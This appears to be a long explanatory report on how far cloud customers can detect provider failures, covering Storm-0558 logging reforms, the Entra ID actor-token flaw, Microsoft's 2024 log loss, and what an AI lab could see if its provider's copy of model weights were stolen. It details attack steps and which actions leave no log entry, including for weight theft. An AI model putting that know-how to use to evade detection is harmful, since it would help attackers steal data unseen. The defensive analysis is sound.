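Eleven of the Cyber Safety Review Board's 25 recommendations concern what customers and the public can learn when a provider fails. Two things have clearly improved since the review. Microsoft's standard business licences now include the mailbox log that only premium customers had in 2023, and both Microsoft and Google publish entries for some flaws in their own clouds. But the common logging standard the Board wanted does not appear to exist, and the US government has shortened the time its agencies must keep logs.

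### The logs that Microsoft opened

The Board wanted providers to stop selling detailed security logs as a paid extra (Recommendation 4). According to CISA's *Microsoft Expanded Cloud Logs Implementation Playbook* (2025), a guide for security staff, Microsoft started opening its premium logs to cheaper licences in September 2023, seven months before the review appeared, and finished in June 2024. In February 2024 CISA announced that every federal agency using Microsoft's audit service would get the logs, whatever its licence. Among businesses, the change benefits customers with E3 licences, the tier below the premium one.

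Recommendation 10 went further and described a minimum for every provider. Microsoft's standard licences meet some of it.

| What the Board asked for | What E3 and G3 customers get from Microsoft |
|---|---|
| A record of all access to business data | Mail that someone opens or copies, but some Teams records only when a program fetches the messages |
| A record of the provider's own access | CISA's guide lists mailbox owners, delegates and administrators, with no separate category for Microsoft's staff |
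| No extra charge | Free in Microsoft's own portal |
| Six months' retention | 180 days, up from 90 |
| Logging by default | Yes, except for the text of users' searches |

These logs would have helped most of the victims in 2023. Microsoft contacted the Commerce Department on 23 June, and 180 days of mailbox records would have let the department search back to 25 December 2022, almost five months before the first known theft. The British investigators could have checked what Microsoft told them about earlier activity. Neither could have searched the whole period in which Exchange Online accepted the wrong kind of key, because it began earlier in 2022.

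The Teams gap matters for organisations that discuss sensitive business in chat. Exchange Online records mail reads from any program, but Microsoft logs the reading of a Teams message only when a program requests it through the Graph API, its interface for software. An intruder who opens the same chat in the ordinary Teams app does not trigger that log entry.

Customers have to switch on the search records themselves, with a command for each mailbox. These records contain the words the user typed, so they can reveal what an intruder was looking for. But the command also stops Microsoft from automatically adding new event types to the log of the mailbox owner's activity, so customers then have to add them by hand.

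As of January 2025, Microsoft's licences for small firms (Business Basic, Standard and Premium) came with auditing switched off. Microsoft planned to change this, but until it did, these firms had to find the setting and turn it on themselves, although they were the customers least likely to have security staff.

### The missing common standard

The Board wanted CISA to lead a task force in which providers would agree on a minimum standard. CISA does not appear to have set up that task force. The separate Cloud Safe Task Force's *National Cloud Cyber Feed Initiative* (2024) proposes a live feed of security information from the major American providers to federal bodies such as CISA and US Cyber Command. The feed could help the government warn customers, but it would not give customers any logs.

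Without a standard, each provider decides what its customers get. Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud both record administrative changes by default and for free. Amazon keeps these records searchable for 90 days and Google for 400. Neither generally records reads of stored files unless the customer turns on that log, and the customer then pays by volume. A customer who keeps the defaults generally has no log of who read its files, much as the Commerce Department had no log of who read its email in June 2023.

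Recommendation 24 would have used the government's buying power by asking FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, to make providers log access to sensitive data and give customers those logs free of charge. The Board cited AU-2, which covers the choice of events to log, as an example of a control to strengthen.

FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability*, whose underlying catalogue dates from May 2026, adds no requirements to that control and leaves the event types and retention period blank. None of its controls on event types, retention or review requires a provider to give customers free logs. The rules FedRAMP launched in June 2026 call for tamper-resistant central logging and continual review, according to its *Monitoring, Logging, and Auditing* (2026), but these requirements concern the provider's own security work. Leaving out free customer logs is a missed opportunity,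 because a provider can ignore a recommendation much more easily than a condition of selling to the government.

### What CISA tells security teams to look for

CISA's guide recommends an approach similar to the State Department's. It includes a ready-made query that counts how often each application reads mail each day, and it recommends investigating applications that appear for the first time, open several mailboxes or suddenly become more active. CISA gives no alert threshold because the right one differs between organisations.

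Customers can use the search records to look for an intruder whichever application the intruder uses. In CISA's example, a search for "incident response plan" is normal from someone in cybersecurity. If people in accounting and payroll search for the same phrase within a short time, an intruder may be running a list of searches from several stolen accounts.

The logs also carry a session identifier, which comes from the login token and stays the same until the user logs in again. Analysts can use it to separate an intruder's activity from the owner's, even if the intruder changes IP address or program. This provides some of the linking between tokens that the Board wanted. The identifier is less reliable against a thief with a signing key, who writes the token's contents, though a session with no matching login would be a strong clue that the token was forged.

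Logging pauses after a mailbox generates more than 1,000 entries in a day. CISA cites Microsoft's figure that this happens to fewer than 1% of mailboxes, so a pause can be a sign of misuse.

### Why more logs do not bring detection by themselves

Microsoft keeps the free copy of the logs in its own portal. An organisation that wants automatic alerts, or wants to compare mail records with those from its other systems, usually copies everything into a separate search system, which costs money. CISA warned agencies that the new events could increase the size of their logs as much as tenfold. When agencies asked whether the government would cover the cost, CISA said that neither it nor the White House budget office would, and told them to raise it with their suppliers.

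Suppose, with invented figures, that an organisation sends 5 gigabytes of logs a day to a search system that charges $4 a gigabyte. It pays $7,300 a year just to load them, or $73,000 at ten times the volume. It can save money by sending only some of the events, but then it has to guess in advance which ones an intruder will trigger.

The data also has to arrive intact. Some agencies told CISA that events reached Splunk, a widely used search system, with information missing, though they looked complete in Microsoft's portal. CISA thought the fault lay with Splunk. Other agencies saw only some of the event types they expected. Such faults are dangerous because nobody notices them in daily work. If the application identifier field is empty, a rule like Big Yellow Taxi may not raise an alert, and analysts will think nothing has happened.

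Even a complete log is only useful to customers with skilled staff. CISA told agencies that they could use the logs to hunt for intruders but would first need to put some effort into processing them. Its guide says security teams typically use the mailbox log after an incident, to work out what an intruder read. A small organisation could realistically aim to do the same, though it will probably still hear about the intrusion from someone else.

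### Federal agencies may keep less

The US government has also had trouble with the volume of logs. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) introduced logging rules for agencies in 2021, after the SolarWinds attack. At the time, it called visibility into cloud providers and other outside companies invaluable, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). The rules required agencies to keep Microsoft's audit logs for 30 months.

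OMB withdrew the rules on 22 May 2026. In OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), director Russell Vought wrote that keeping "vast quantities of logging data without clear utility" had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Agencies must now be able to search their logs for six months and retrieve them for a year, down from 30 months under the old rules.

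This does little harm to detection, which depends mostly on recent records, and may even help if agencies spend the savings on analysts. But it makes old intrusions harder to reconstruct, and provider failures can take a long time to come to light. If a provider announced that a thief had held one of its keys for two years, an agency that keeps only the new minimum could search half of that period, while the old rules would have let it search all of it.

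The memorandum is also inconsistent about the six months. It calls them a minimum, but requires them only at the top level of its scale of progress, "Optimal", which has no initial deadline. The highest level with an initial deadline, "Advanced", requires only three months of searchable logs, so an agency short of money could easily settle for that.

The rules require logs that show which items someone accessed, so mailbox reads remain covered. They also call for logs that help determine how an attacker got in. No log available to the State Department in 2023 could have done that. The rules apply to systems that outside companies run for an agency, but the agency, not the company, has to comply. OMB gave CISA until 20 August 2026 to publish a detailed design, and the agencies' deadlines run from the date it is published.

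### Public entries for flaws that customers cannot fix

A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Its number lets customers, researchers and governments know they are discussing the same flaw. For software that customers install, the entry prompts them to apply the fix. That prompt is less useful for cloud flaws, which the provider usually fixes alone.

In 2019 the catalogue's rules began to allow entries for cloud flaws that customers had to help resolve, according to Microsoft's *Anatomy of a Cloud Service Security Update* (2022). Microsoft made the same distinction. In 2022, after criticism from Amit Yoran, head of the security company Tenable, it told a reporter that it had fixed the problems Tenable found and that customers did not need to do anything, according to The Record's *Debate rages over Microsoft vulnerability practices after Follina, Azure issues*.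 Aaron Turner, a former member of Microsoft's security team, saw both sides of the argument and said the company wanted to be free to run its cloud as it saw fit.

Recommendation 17 asked providers to publish an entry for every vulnerability, including those that need no customer action, and gave Microsoft's faulty token check as an example. In June 2024, two months after the review, Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* announced a new class of entries for cloud services. Google Cloud has also promised entries for critical flaws that customers do not have to fix, and marks them with a special tag, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*. Google's promise is narrower than the Board's request, which covered flaws of every severity.

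Both companies now publish such entries. These examples come from Security Point Break (2026), a security news site, and Google Cloud's *Security bulletins*.

| Entry | Service | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-24989 | Microsoft Power Pages, for building websites | Attackers used it to gain extra rights before Microsoft repaired it |
| CVE-2026-42826 | Azure DevOps, for software development | Severity 10 out of 10; no customer action needed |
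| CVE-2026-14934 | Google's BigQuery, Dataform and Colab Enterprise | An attacker could take over another tenant's repository; no customer action needed |
| CVE-2026-93327 | Google's Application Integration | A logged-in user could run code of his own; no customer action needed |

Disclosed flaws that require nothing from customers are hard to count. Google Cloud had numbered at least 73 security bulletins for 2026 by September, but some of them cover flaws that customers must deal with themselves.

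Customers can learn from these entries that a flaw existed and that the provider fixed it, but the entries are much less useful for finding out whether anyone exploited it. Google's entry on the repository takeover omits when the flaw first appeared and whether anyone had exploited it, so a worried customer would have to search its own logs without knowing how far back to go. The Power Pages flaw is an encouraging exception because CISA put it on its public list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, which gave owners of those sites a good reason to check their records.

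A catalogue entry would not have warned anyone about Storm-0558 in time, because providers generally publish entries after they fix the flaw. It would also have covered only the missing issuer check, which was a software flaw. The catalogue does not cover the theft of signing keys, so a provider could publish every flaw it finds without disclosing that a key was stolen.

The Board hoped the entries would help customers compare the security of their suppliers. The number of entries is a poor measure of security, because a provider that looks hard for flaws and admits to them will have more entries than one that does neither. How long a provider took to repair a flaw and whether it says anything about misuse are more informative.

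### Reporting intrusions and correcting mistakes

In Recommendation 14, the Cyber Safety Review Board asked American providers to report every suspected state-backed attack on their systems to the US government, even when no law requires it. It also asked CISA and OMB to consider writing this duty into contracts. Customers would benefit indirectly, because government investigators can compare reports from several providers and obtain evidence that customers cannot, such as the disk of the attackers' rented server.

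Recommendation 15 is that providers should say what they do not know, as well as what they know, in the first days of an incident. If Microsoft had presented token theft from phones as one guess among several in June 2023, the British investigators might have collected fewer phones and asked more questions about Microsoft's own systems. Providers have reason to hold back, because early guesses are often wrong and customers may act on them. But labelling a guess as a guess is still better than silence, particularly for a customer that has to decide that day whether to shut down its mail.

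Under Recommendation 16, providers should promptly correct significant errors in what they have told customers. Microsoft has promised to act on the Board's recommendations, presumably including this one. But the Board set no deadline for corrections, and Microsoft took six months to correct its crash-dump account. A large customer could ask for a contract that requires corrections within a fixed number of days, but a small one is unlikely to get such a term.

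CISA's guide, published ten months after the correction, still states as fact that Storm-0558 obtained the key late in 2021, though Microsoft had not established the date. A security team that relied on that date might not search earlier records. The guide, which Microsoft helped develop, also says Microsoft used the mailbox log to identify everyone the group had targeted. That can't be the whole explanation, because few if any victims besides the State Department had that log.

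### Reaching the victims

Some victims mistook Microsoft's warnings for spam, so the Board proposed changes to victim notification. The best known is a phone alert for serious cases (Recommendation 18). Some phones can already show a system message when someone has broken into the owner's cloud account, and the Board wanted to build on that. A system message is harder to fake than an email, but it does not reach people who never linked the account to a phone.

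Cloud providers, phone makers and the government would also have to agree on when to send an alert and what it should look like, and the Board did not put any of them in charge. People would soon ignore an alert that appeared too often, as some ignored the emails.

Under Recommendation 19, providers should identify the accounts whose compromise would threaten national security, confirm that the owners have received the warning, and tell them what to do next. Confirming receipt seems the most useful of these steps and needs no new technology. In 2023 the FBI in effect did this for Microsoft by contacting people directly. Identifying the sensitive accounts is harder, because a provider cannot tell from a personal Hotmail address that its owner works for the State Department. It would need a list from employers or from the officials themselves, and that list would be an attractive target for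 spies.

Under Recommendation 20, providers and the government would connect victims with the right agencies and with each other. In 2023 Microsoft could not freely share victims' details without their consent. An organisation can partly remove this obstacle beforehand by telling its provider in writing which agency the provider may inform after a breach.

### The yearly check

Under Recommendation 7, CISA would have checked the major providers' security practices every year and published the results, letting customers compare providers without trusting each one's own account. The trade publication Inside Cybersecurity expected CISA to begin this work as a result of the review (*Cyber safety board report directs CISA to verify cloud security best practices*, 2024).

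Customers cannot see from their own logs how a provider stores its signing keys, so even a short published answer would be useful. Its value would depend on how CISA checked it. Providers would mostly answer a questionnaire with promises. In 2021, for example, Microsoft could have truthfully answered that it had a plan to automate key replacement. CISA would have to ask for evidence, such as the age of the oldest key a provider's services still accept.

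The check would also need staff and somebody to insist on it, which is difficult with a smaller CISA and a Board without members.

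## Provider failures that customer logs did not record

The State Department caught Storm-0558 because Exchange Online had logged the group's reads of its mail. In other provider failures, customers have had less evidence in their logs. In 2024 Microsoft lost some customer logs, and in 2025 a researcher found that an attacker could have read any organisation's Entra ID directory without leaving a log entry.

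### A token that worked in every tenant

In *One Token to rule them all* (2025), Dirk-jan Mollema, founder of the Dutch company Outsider Security, describes a flaw he found in July 2025. He says it could have given him control of every Entra ID tenant in the world, except probably those in Microsoft's national clouds, which use their own signing keys.

Microsoft's services sometimes have to act for a user in another service, as when Exchange looks something up in the directory for her. For this they use an actor token, which Microsoft had not documented. Microsoft signs the token, and it lasts 24 hours. Exchange then puts it inside an impersonation token, which names the user. The impersonation token is unsigned, so a program with one actor token can name any user.

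That design is already weak, but Microsoft meant it to work only within one tenant. The Azure AD Graph API, an old interface through which programs read and change an organisation's directory, failed to enforce that limit because it did not check that the tenant in the signed actor token matched the tenant in the unsigned one.

Mollema discovered this when he requested an actor token in his own test tenant and wrote a different tenant into the impersonation token. He expected a refusal but got an error indicating that the user did not exist in that tenant. When he entered the identifier of a user who did exist, the interface returned the data.

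The mistake resembles the missing issuer check in Exchange Online, but Storm-0558 needed a stolen key. Mollema told The Stack (2025) that an attacker who knew about actor tokens could have requested one in a trial tenant.

The attacker also needed the victim's tenant ID, which is public, and a netId, a number that Microsoft assigns to each user. Mollema describes three ways to get a netId, including reading it from an old access token, even an expired one, and guessing it, which is possible because Microsoft assigns the numbers in sequence. If an organisation's 10,000 users were spread evenly over 100 million numbers, a guesser would need about 10,000 tries on average. Real netIds are not spread so evenly, but Mollema estimated that guessing would take minutes to hours for any tenant.

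The quickest way to spread between tenants was through guest accounts. When one organisation invites another's employee into its tenant, its directory stores her netId. An attacker inside the host's tenant could read it and then impersonate her in her employer's tenant, where the directory would list more guests. This took two requests per tenant. Mollema noticed that Microsoft's own tenant would be among the first compromised, since customers often invite its consultants as guests. He tested the individual steps only in his own tenants, so nobody knows how fast such an attack would have spread.

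### What the victim's log would have contained

| Attacker's step | Entry in the victim's log |
|---|---|
| Gets an actor token in a tenant of their own | None |
| Looks up the victim's tenant ID | None |
| Finds the netId of any user there | None |
| Reads the directory as that user and lists the administrators | None |
| Writes a new token that names an administrator | None |
| Creates an account or adds a credential to an application | Usually an audit entry under the administrator's name |

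The attacker could have read staff's personal details, group memberships, security policies, the list of applications and any BitLocker keys (which unlock encrypted Windows disks) that the organisation stored in Entra ID, without leaving a trace. No setting would have protected customers, because actor tokens bypassed Conditional Access, the feature customers use to restrict who may log in and from where.

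The flaw did not give direct access to mailboxes, so the attacker would have had to use an administrator's powers to make a change, such as creating an account with full rights. The administrative log was the customer's best chance of detecting the attack, because reading data through the flaw left no record in the customer's logs. In 2023, by contrast, Storm-0558 was detected because its reading of mail was logged.

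Big Yellow Taxi would not have fired on the directory reads. It might have detected the attacker later, when he read mail, unless he had added his own credential to an application already on the department's list.

Even the audit entries were easy to mistake for an administrator's ordinary work, because they carried a real administrator's login name. But Mollema found that they paired it with the display name of a Microsoft product, such as Exchange. He and two fellow researchers wrote a search for that combination. It excludes group changes, because some Microsoft products legitimately produce the same combination when they change groups.

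### Two months before customers knew what to look for

Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, the day he found it, and Microsoft fixed it worldwide by 17 July. On 6 August, Microsoft also stopped applications in customers' tenants from getting actor tokens for the old interface. The public CVE entry followed on 4 September, and Mollema published his account on 17 September.

Microsoft repaired the flaw quickly, and it made sense to withhold the details until the repair was finished. But *Microsoft's Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025), the company's advisory, gives customers nothing to search for and says they don't need to act. That is true of the repair, but much less true of finding out whether they had been attacked. Mollema's search appeared 62 days after the fix, so a customer needed more than two months of audit records to find even an attack made the day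 before the fix.

Microsoft also seems to have underrated the flaw at first. It described the attack as highly complex, and The Stack reported a severity score of 9 out of 10. On 18 September, the day after Mollema explained his method, Microsoft changed the complexity to low, and the score is now 10.

The advisory marks the flaw as not exploited. Tom Gallagher of Microsoft's Security Response Center was a little more careful, telling The Stack that the company had "found no evidence of abuse". Neither statement gives the age of the flaw or the period that Microsoft searched. Microsoft could have looked for actor tokens from one tenant being used to open another, if its internal records included both tenants. Its assurance therefore has some value, but customers could not check it for the steps that their logs did not record.

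Mollema thinks Microsoft should never have built actor tokens this way, since nobody can revoke them and no log records when they are issued. Shortly before his discovery, Microsoft had announced that it was removing such practices from its systems, but he complained that it did not disclose how many of its services still used them.

### A log for the old interface

When Mollema published, Microsoft offered customers a log of requests to the newer directory interface, but a log for the old one was available only in a very limited preview. According to *Elastic's Azure AD Graph Activity Logs*, the log for the old interface reached customers in early 2026. It is off by default, so administrators have to select it in their settings, even if they already collect other Entra ID logs. Elastic lists a paid Entra ID licence (P1 or P2) among the requirements.

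Switching the log on may not be enough either. In *Diagnostic Settings and Logging*, posted on Microsoft's help forum on 5 May 2026, DeJesus (2026) reported that he had switched it on and sent requests to the old interface, but no entries appeared, although his other logs worked. A forum moderator replied that the log did not seem to be generally available and might not record events in every tenant. Elastic, however, received entries from a live tenant, and the security writer Appel gives instructions for selecting and testing the log. Microsoft has probably extended it to tenants gradually, so a customer should send a few test requests before relying on it.

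In Elastic's test, Mollema's research tool made about 2,000 requests in roughly a minute as it copied a directory, which is easy to spot. An attacker who wanted only the list of administrators would make far fewer requests and could stay below the limit of 500 in Elastic's rule for that tool. The log also records nothing from before a customer turns it on, so it cannot show whether anyone used the flaw before July 2025.

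### The weeks when Microsoft lost logs

Microsoft runs monitoring agents, small programs that collect log entries on its servers and send them to a central store. On 2 September 2024, a change intended to fix another problem in log collection caused some agents to stop sending entries, though they kept collecting them.

*Digitpatrox's Microsoft warns it lost some customer's security logs for a month* reproduces Microsoft's explanation of how this destroyed data. Each agent kept its unsent entries in a store of limited size. When the store was full, the agent overwrote the oldest entries with new ones. Restarting the agent made it send whatever was left. If an agent collected *r* gigabytes a day, had room for *C* gigabytes and waited *t* days for a restart, the loss was

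lost = max(0, *rt* − *C*)

As a hypothetical example, an agent that collected 1 gigabyte of logs a day and could store 10 would have lost the oldest 4 gigabytes after 14 days. Servers that produced few logs could have lost nothing while busy ones lost the most, which helps explain why the gaps were partial.

Microsoft noticed the problem on 5 September but had no workaround until 19 September, when it began periodically restarting agents or whole servers. The cloud security company Mitiga (2024) summarised the dates for each service.

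| Service | Dates in 2024 | What was incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Entra ID | 5 September to 3 October | Sign-in and activity logs |
| Sentinel, for security monitoring | 5 September to 3 October | Security alerts and the events behind them |
| Azure Monitor | 5 September to 3 October | Diagnostic logs |
| Azure Healthcare APIs | 7 to 20 September | Diagnostic logs |
| Azure Logic Apps, for automated tasks | 8 to 20 September | Platform logs |
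| Azure Trusted Signing | 8 to 27 September | Records of signing |
| Power Platform | 9 to 19 September | Minor discrepancies in reports |
| Azure Virtual Desktop | 14 to 29 September | Application logs |

The mailbox log that exposed Storm-0558 is not on the list, so a rule like Big Yellow Taxi may have kept working. The list does include sign-in logs, which matter for the more common kinds of attack. Mitiga pointed out that a customer might have missed a successful password-guessing attack, or an attacker who repeatedly sent a user login prompts until she approved one.

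Microsoft told customers that the failure was "not related to any security compromise", which describes only the cause of the gap. An ordinary intruder could still have got into a customer's tenant during those weeks, and the customer's records may no longer show whether that happened.

### A notice that analysts could not open

Microsoft created its notice in the Microsoft 365 message centre on 3 October, according to *cloudscout.one's Multiple Services* (2024), a public record of such messages. That was 28 days after the company noticed the problem. Only a Global Administrator or someone with a special privacy role could open the notice, so security analysts who used the logs every day might not have been able to read it. Microsoft added its final review in mid-October.

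*Microsoft tells customers it lost log data for key security products* (Business Insider, 2024) made the loss public on 4 October. The notice it quoted dated the loss to 2 to 19 September, but Microsoft's later review extended the period to 3 October for some services. A customer who read only the first notice would have trusted two more weeks of logs that might have been incomplete.

John Sheehan, a Microsoft vice president, said that the company had informed all affected customers. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two that had lost data and heard nothing. Two is a small number, and they may have received a notice that nobody with the right role opened, but Mitiga's advice not to treat silence as proof was sound.

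Mitiga suggested that customers check their own copies of the logs for a drop in volume. This works for large gaps. Suppose an organisation averages 100,000 entries a day, with a standard deviation of 5,000, and investigates any day with fewer than 85,000 entries, which is three standard deviations below the average. On an average day, Microsoft could lose up to 15% of the log without triggering the check, and an intruder's login might be a single entry.

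Mitiga also promoted its own log storage service, which would not have recovered the missing entries because they never left Microsoft's servers. An outside archive can still help by preserving the earlier log volumes that a customer needs for comparison.

Between 19 June and 29 July 2024, some customers' Entra ID sign-in logs lacked the final error results of logins that used a second factor, such as a code from a phone. This was the second gap in those logs within a few months. The software company Graphisoft passed on Microsoft's notice on its status page on 9 September, six weeks after the gap ended (*Microsoft Incident*, 2024). A customer investigating a stolen password in July might have been unable to tell how the second check had ended.

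Some logging faults delay records without destroying them. In May 2026 Microsoft's sign-in records reached customers late, and *Abnormal Security's Account Takeover* (2026) reported that none were lost. Abnormal Security, which monitors those records for stolen accounts, had to reprocess them after the repair. A delay gives an intruder extra time, but investigators can still reconstruct events afterwards.

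### Oracle customers and the leaked samples

In March 2025 a hacker offered to sell login data that he claimed to have taken from Oracle Cloud. Oracle denied that anyone had breached its cloud. Some customers compared samples of the data with their own records and found that the samples matched. In April Oracle told customers that a hacker had taken user names from two obsolete servers, which it said had never been part of Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, its main cloud platform.

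These customers relied on evidence from the thief rather than from a log. A match between a leaked sample and a customer's own records is good evidence that the data is real, but it does not show which server the data came from or how the thief got in. The contents can help to date the theft, because a list that includes someone hired in January cannot be older than January. Customers can also create a few dummy accounts in advance that exist with only one provider. If one appears in a leak, it is a strong clue to the source. Finding nothing in a sample tells a customer very little, because sellers usually show only part of what they have.

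### Nothing recorded, an effect recorded, or the log lost

Some failures left no entry in customers' logs, some left entries that recorded an effect but not its cause, and some damaged the logs themselves. The Entra ID flaw belongs to the first two groups, because reading the directory left no entry but changing it usually left one. The Oracle case is hard to place without knowing what customers' logs contained.

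| Failure | Who found it | Customers' own logs | Time until the public knew | Provider's position on abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-0558, 2023 | The State Department | Effect recorded, if the customer had the premium log | 25 days after the department's call | Confirmed |
| Entra ID flaw, reading the directory | Mollema | Nothing recorded | 52 days to the CVE entry, 65 to Mollema's account | Found no evidence |
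| Entra ID flaw, changing the directory | Mollema | Effect usually recorded | Same | Same |
| Log loss, September 2024 | Microsoft | Partly lost | 29 days after Microsoft noticed | Not caused by a compromise |
| Oracle claims, 2025 | The hacker made them public | Unclear | Public from the start | Denied a cloud breach, then acknowledged stolen user names |

The State Department's discovery is the only one in the table that a customer made from its own logs. The table can include only failures that somebody found and made public, so it doesn't show how often customers discover provider failures this way.

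The way people find failures probably makes logs look better than they are. In an invented example, half of all intrusions through a provider leave an effect in customers' logs and half leave nothing. Customers or providers discover 50% of those that leave an effect and 5% of the others. Among the discovered intrusions, the share with a log entry would be

0.50 / (0.50 + 0.05) ≈ 91%

although the true share is half. Nobody knows the real rates, and a silent intrusion is by its nature the hardest kind to count.

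Researchers' work is skewed the other way, toward flaws that leave no trace. They look for dramatic flaws, and an undetectable one makes a better conference talk than one that sets off alarms. The flaw Mollema found also differs as evidence from Storm-0558's campaign, because it shows what an attacker could have done and there is no sign that anyone did it.

Microsoft accounts for most of the table, but it has very many customers and attracts many researchers. A provider that drew less attention and published nothing would not appear in it, however often it failed.

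## What an AI lab can see if its cloud provider is compromised

An AI company's most valuable files are its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies them can run the model on his own machines without the company's safeguards. Several leading developers keep their weights on rented machines, so a failure at the provider could expose them, just as Microsoft's stolen key exposed the State Department's mail.

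### Where the labs rent their machines

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rents computing power from at least five companies. When it signed its latest deal with Amazon in April 2026, it called Amazon's cloud its "primary training and cloud provider for mission-critical workloads", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Amazon has set aside a data-centre campus, Rainier, for training and running Anthropic's models, according to Mint's *Explained*. Anthropic also rents from Google, Microsoft and the smaller infrastructure company Lambda, and since May 2026 it has made agreements to use SpaceX's Nvidia machines.

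OpenAI's largest contracts are with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), a tally by the newsletter AIStockWire. OpenAI has published no filing of its own, so its figures are less certain than Anthropic's, which come from the prospectus for its share sale.

| Developer | Provider | Spending commitment |
|---|---|---|
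| OpenAI | Oracle | About $300 billion |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | $250 billion |
| OpenAI | Amazon | About $138 billion (Amazon's total for both labs, less Anthropic's share) |
| Anthropic | Google | At least $121.3 billion |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion |
| Anthropic | Amazon | At least $110 billion |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | At least $47.2 billion |
| Anthropic | Lambda | $41.3 billion, most of which either side may cancel |

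The Google, Microsoft and Lambda figures come from TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google*, which compared the October and November versions of the prospectus. The SpaceX figure comes from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

A contract shows where a lab may run its models, but not which weights are on those machines today. Anthropic has written software that spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. It therefore probably keeps copies of the same weights at several providers. It also plans to lease data centres more directly, but outside partners would still operate the buildings. Google is both lab and provider because it trains its Gemini models in its own data centres.

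A forum post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that a lab's weights are at most as secure as its compute provider. (The RSP is Anthropic's safety policy.) This is right as long as the provider's systems can read the weights, and a lab that keeps its weights with several providers is at most as secure as the weakest. For example, if each provider had a 2% chance per year of a breach that exposed the weights, and the breaches were independent, a lab with one provider would have a 2% chance of having its weights exposed in a year, and a lab with five would have a 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6% chance. Using several providers protects a lab against outages and price rises but makes theft more likely.

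### Five layers and their logs

What a lab can see depends on which layer of the provider's system the attacker controls. The table lists the main log that each of the three largest providers offers for each layer. "On" means that the provider records the events by default, and "off" means that the customer has to turn on recording.

| Layer | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | What leaves no entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
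| Identity system | CloudTrail, on | Cloud Audit Logs, on for account changes and off for token requests | Entra ID sign-in logs, on | Forging a token |
| Stored weight files | CloudTrail data events, off | Data Access audit logs, off | Azure Storage resource logs, off | Reading the provider's disks directly |
| Encryption keys | CloudTrail, on | Data Access audit logs, off | Key Vault logs, off | Copying a key or decrypted weights from memory |
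| Memory of the GPU machine | None | None | None | Any read by the host |
| Provider's staff | No general log | Access Transparency, off | Customer Lockbox, off | Access outside the support procedure |

A program must prove its identity before it can load model weights. On Amazon's cloud, it does this by taking on a role, which CloudTrail records. On Microsoft's, Entra ID records the equivalent login. A forged token, like those used in the Storm-0558 breach, leaves no entry in either log.

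All three providers leave logging of file reads from storage off by default. Training runs can read a huge number of data files, but a lab can log only the reads of its model weights, which make up few of its files. Suppose a model consists of 400 files and the lab's machines load it 5,000 times a day. That makes 2 million log entries, which would cost $20 a day even at a dollar per 100,000 entries. For a company that spends billions on computing, leaving this log off would be hard to excuse.

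Providers encrypt stored files, and an AI lab can choose to have the provider's key service hold a separate key for its model weights. The key service can record each request to use that key, which gives the lab a second record of reads in addition to the storage service's log. This record is less detailed because the storage service may reuse a key for many files without asking again. A request made with a forged token would also appear in it, under the name of the impersonated program. An attacker who takes the decrypted weights from memory leaves no entry because they never contact the key service.

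GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, need the weights in readable form to calculate with them. The provider's software runs underneath the lab's rented machine. Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes the AI company's encrypted service, warns that without confidential computing (hardware that keeps memory encrypted while in use), the infrastructure provider "can read anything in host memory". No provider offers a log of such reads, so the lab can record everything that happens inside its own machine and still miss a copy that the host makes.

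The nearest substitute for a log is attestation, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes it. When a protected machine starts, its hardware calculates and signs fingerprints of the start-up process, the operating system and the lab's program. The lab releases the key to the weights only if these match the fingerprints it expects. This can show the lab that the right program started, but it doesn't record what anyone did to the machine afterwards.

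Attestation also depends on a signing key. According to the paper, the provider must guarantee that the private key used to sign the fingerprints has not leaked. A thief with that key could forge an attestation for his own machine and ask the lab for the key to the weights. The lab would at least have a record of releasing the weights key, but the entry would look correct.

The paper warns that debugging features on AI chips, such as memory dumps, could also leak model weights. Microsoft once blamed a similar file for the loss of the 2016 key. The paper covers only running finished models, not training them, and it notes that insecure backups could defeat the protection. Anthropic gives weight security as one of two main reasons to adopt these tools.

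MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* lists Google, Microsoft's Azure and the Chinese company Tencent among the clouds that already offer confidential virtual machines, which run ordinary software without a rewrite. NVIDIA has published a design for running a developer's proprietary model on machines someone else controls. Neither fact shows how much of any lab's fleet uses this kind of protection.

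**Staff access.** Google's Access Transparency records when its employees open a customer's data and gives a reason, such as a support ticket. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox lets the customer approve or reject an engineer's access during a support case, but it doesn't cover emergencies or cases where an engineer comes across data while repairing the platform. An intruder who took over an engineer's account and used the official support tool would probably leave a record, but it would look like routine support. If the intruder used another internal tool, the lab might see nothing.

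Amazon relies more on design than on a log. It built Nitro, the system beneath its rented machines, to give its operators no way in, and it guarantees this in its service terms. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that outsiders find such claims difficult to verify, though a third party has examined this one. The guarantee is still valuable to customers because a system with no way in would prevent an operator's visit, while a log would only help them discover it.

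The forum post is mostly about provider staff, especially corporate espionage teams at companies that host Anthropic's weights. The three big cloud companies have a motive, since Anthropic's prospectus calls them "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". An outside hacker still seems more likely to be the thief, because a cloud company caught stealing from a customer would put its whole business at risk. The lab's logs would contain equally little evidence of either kind of theft.

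### A forged read of a weight file

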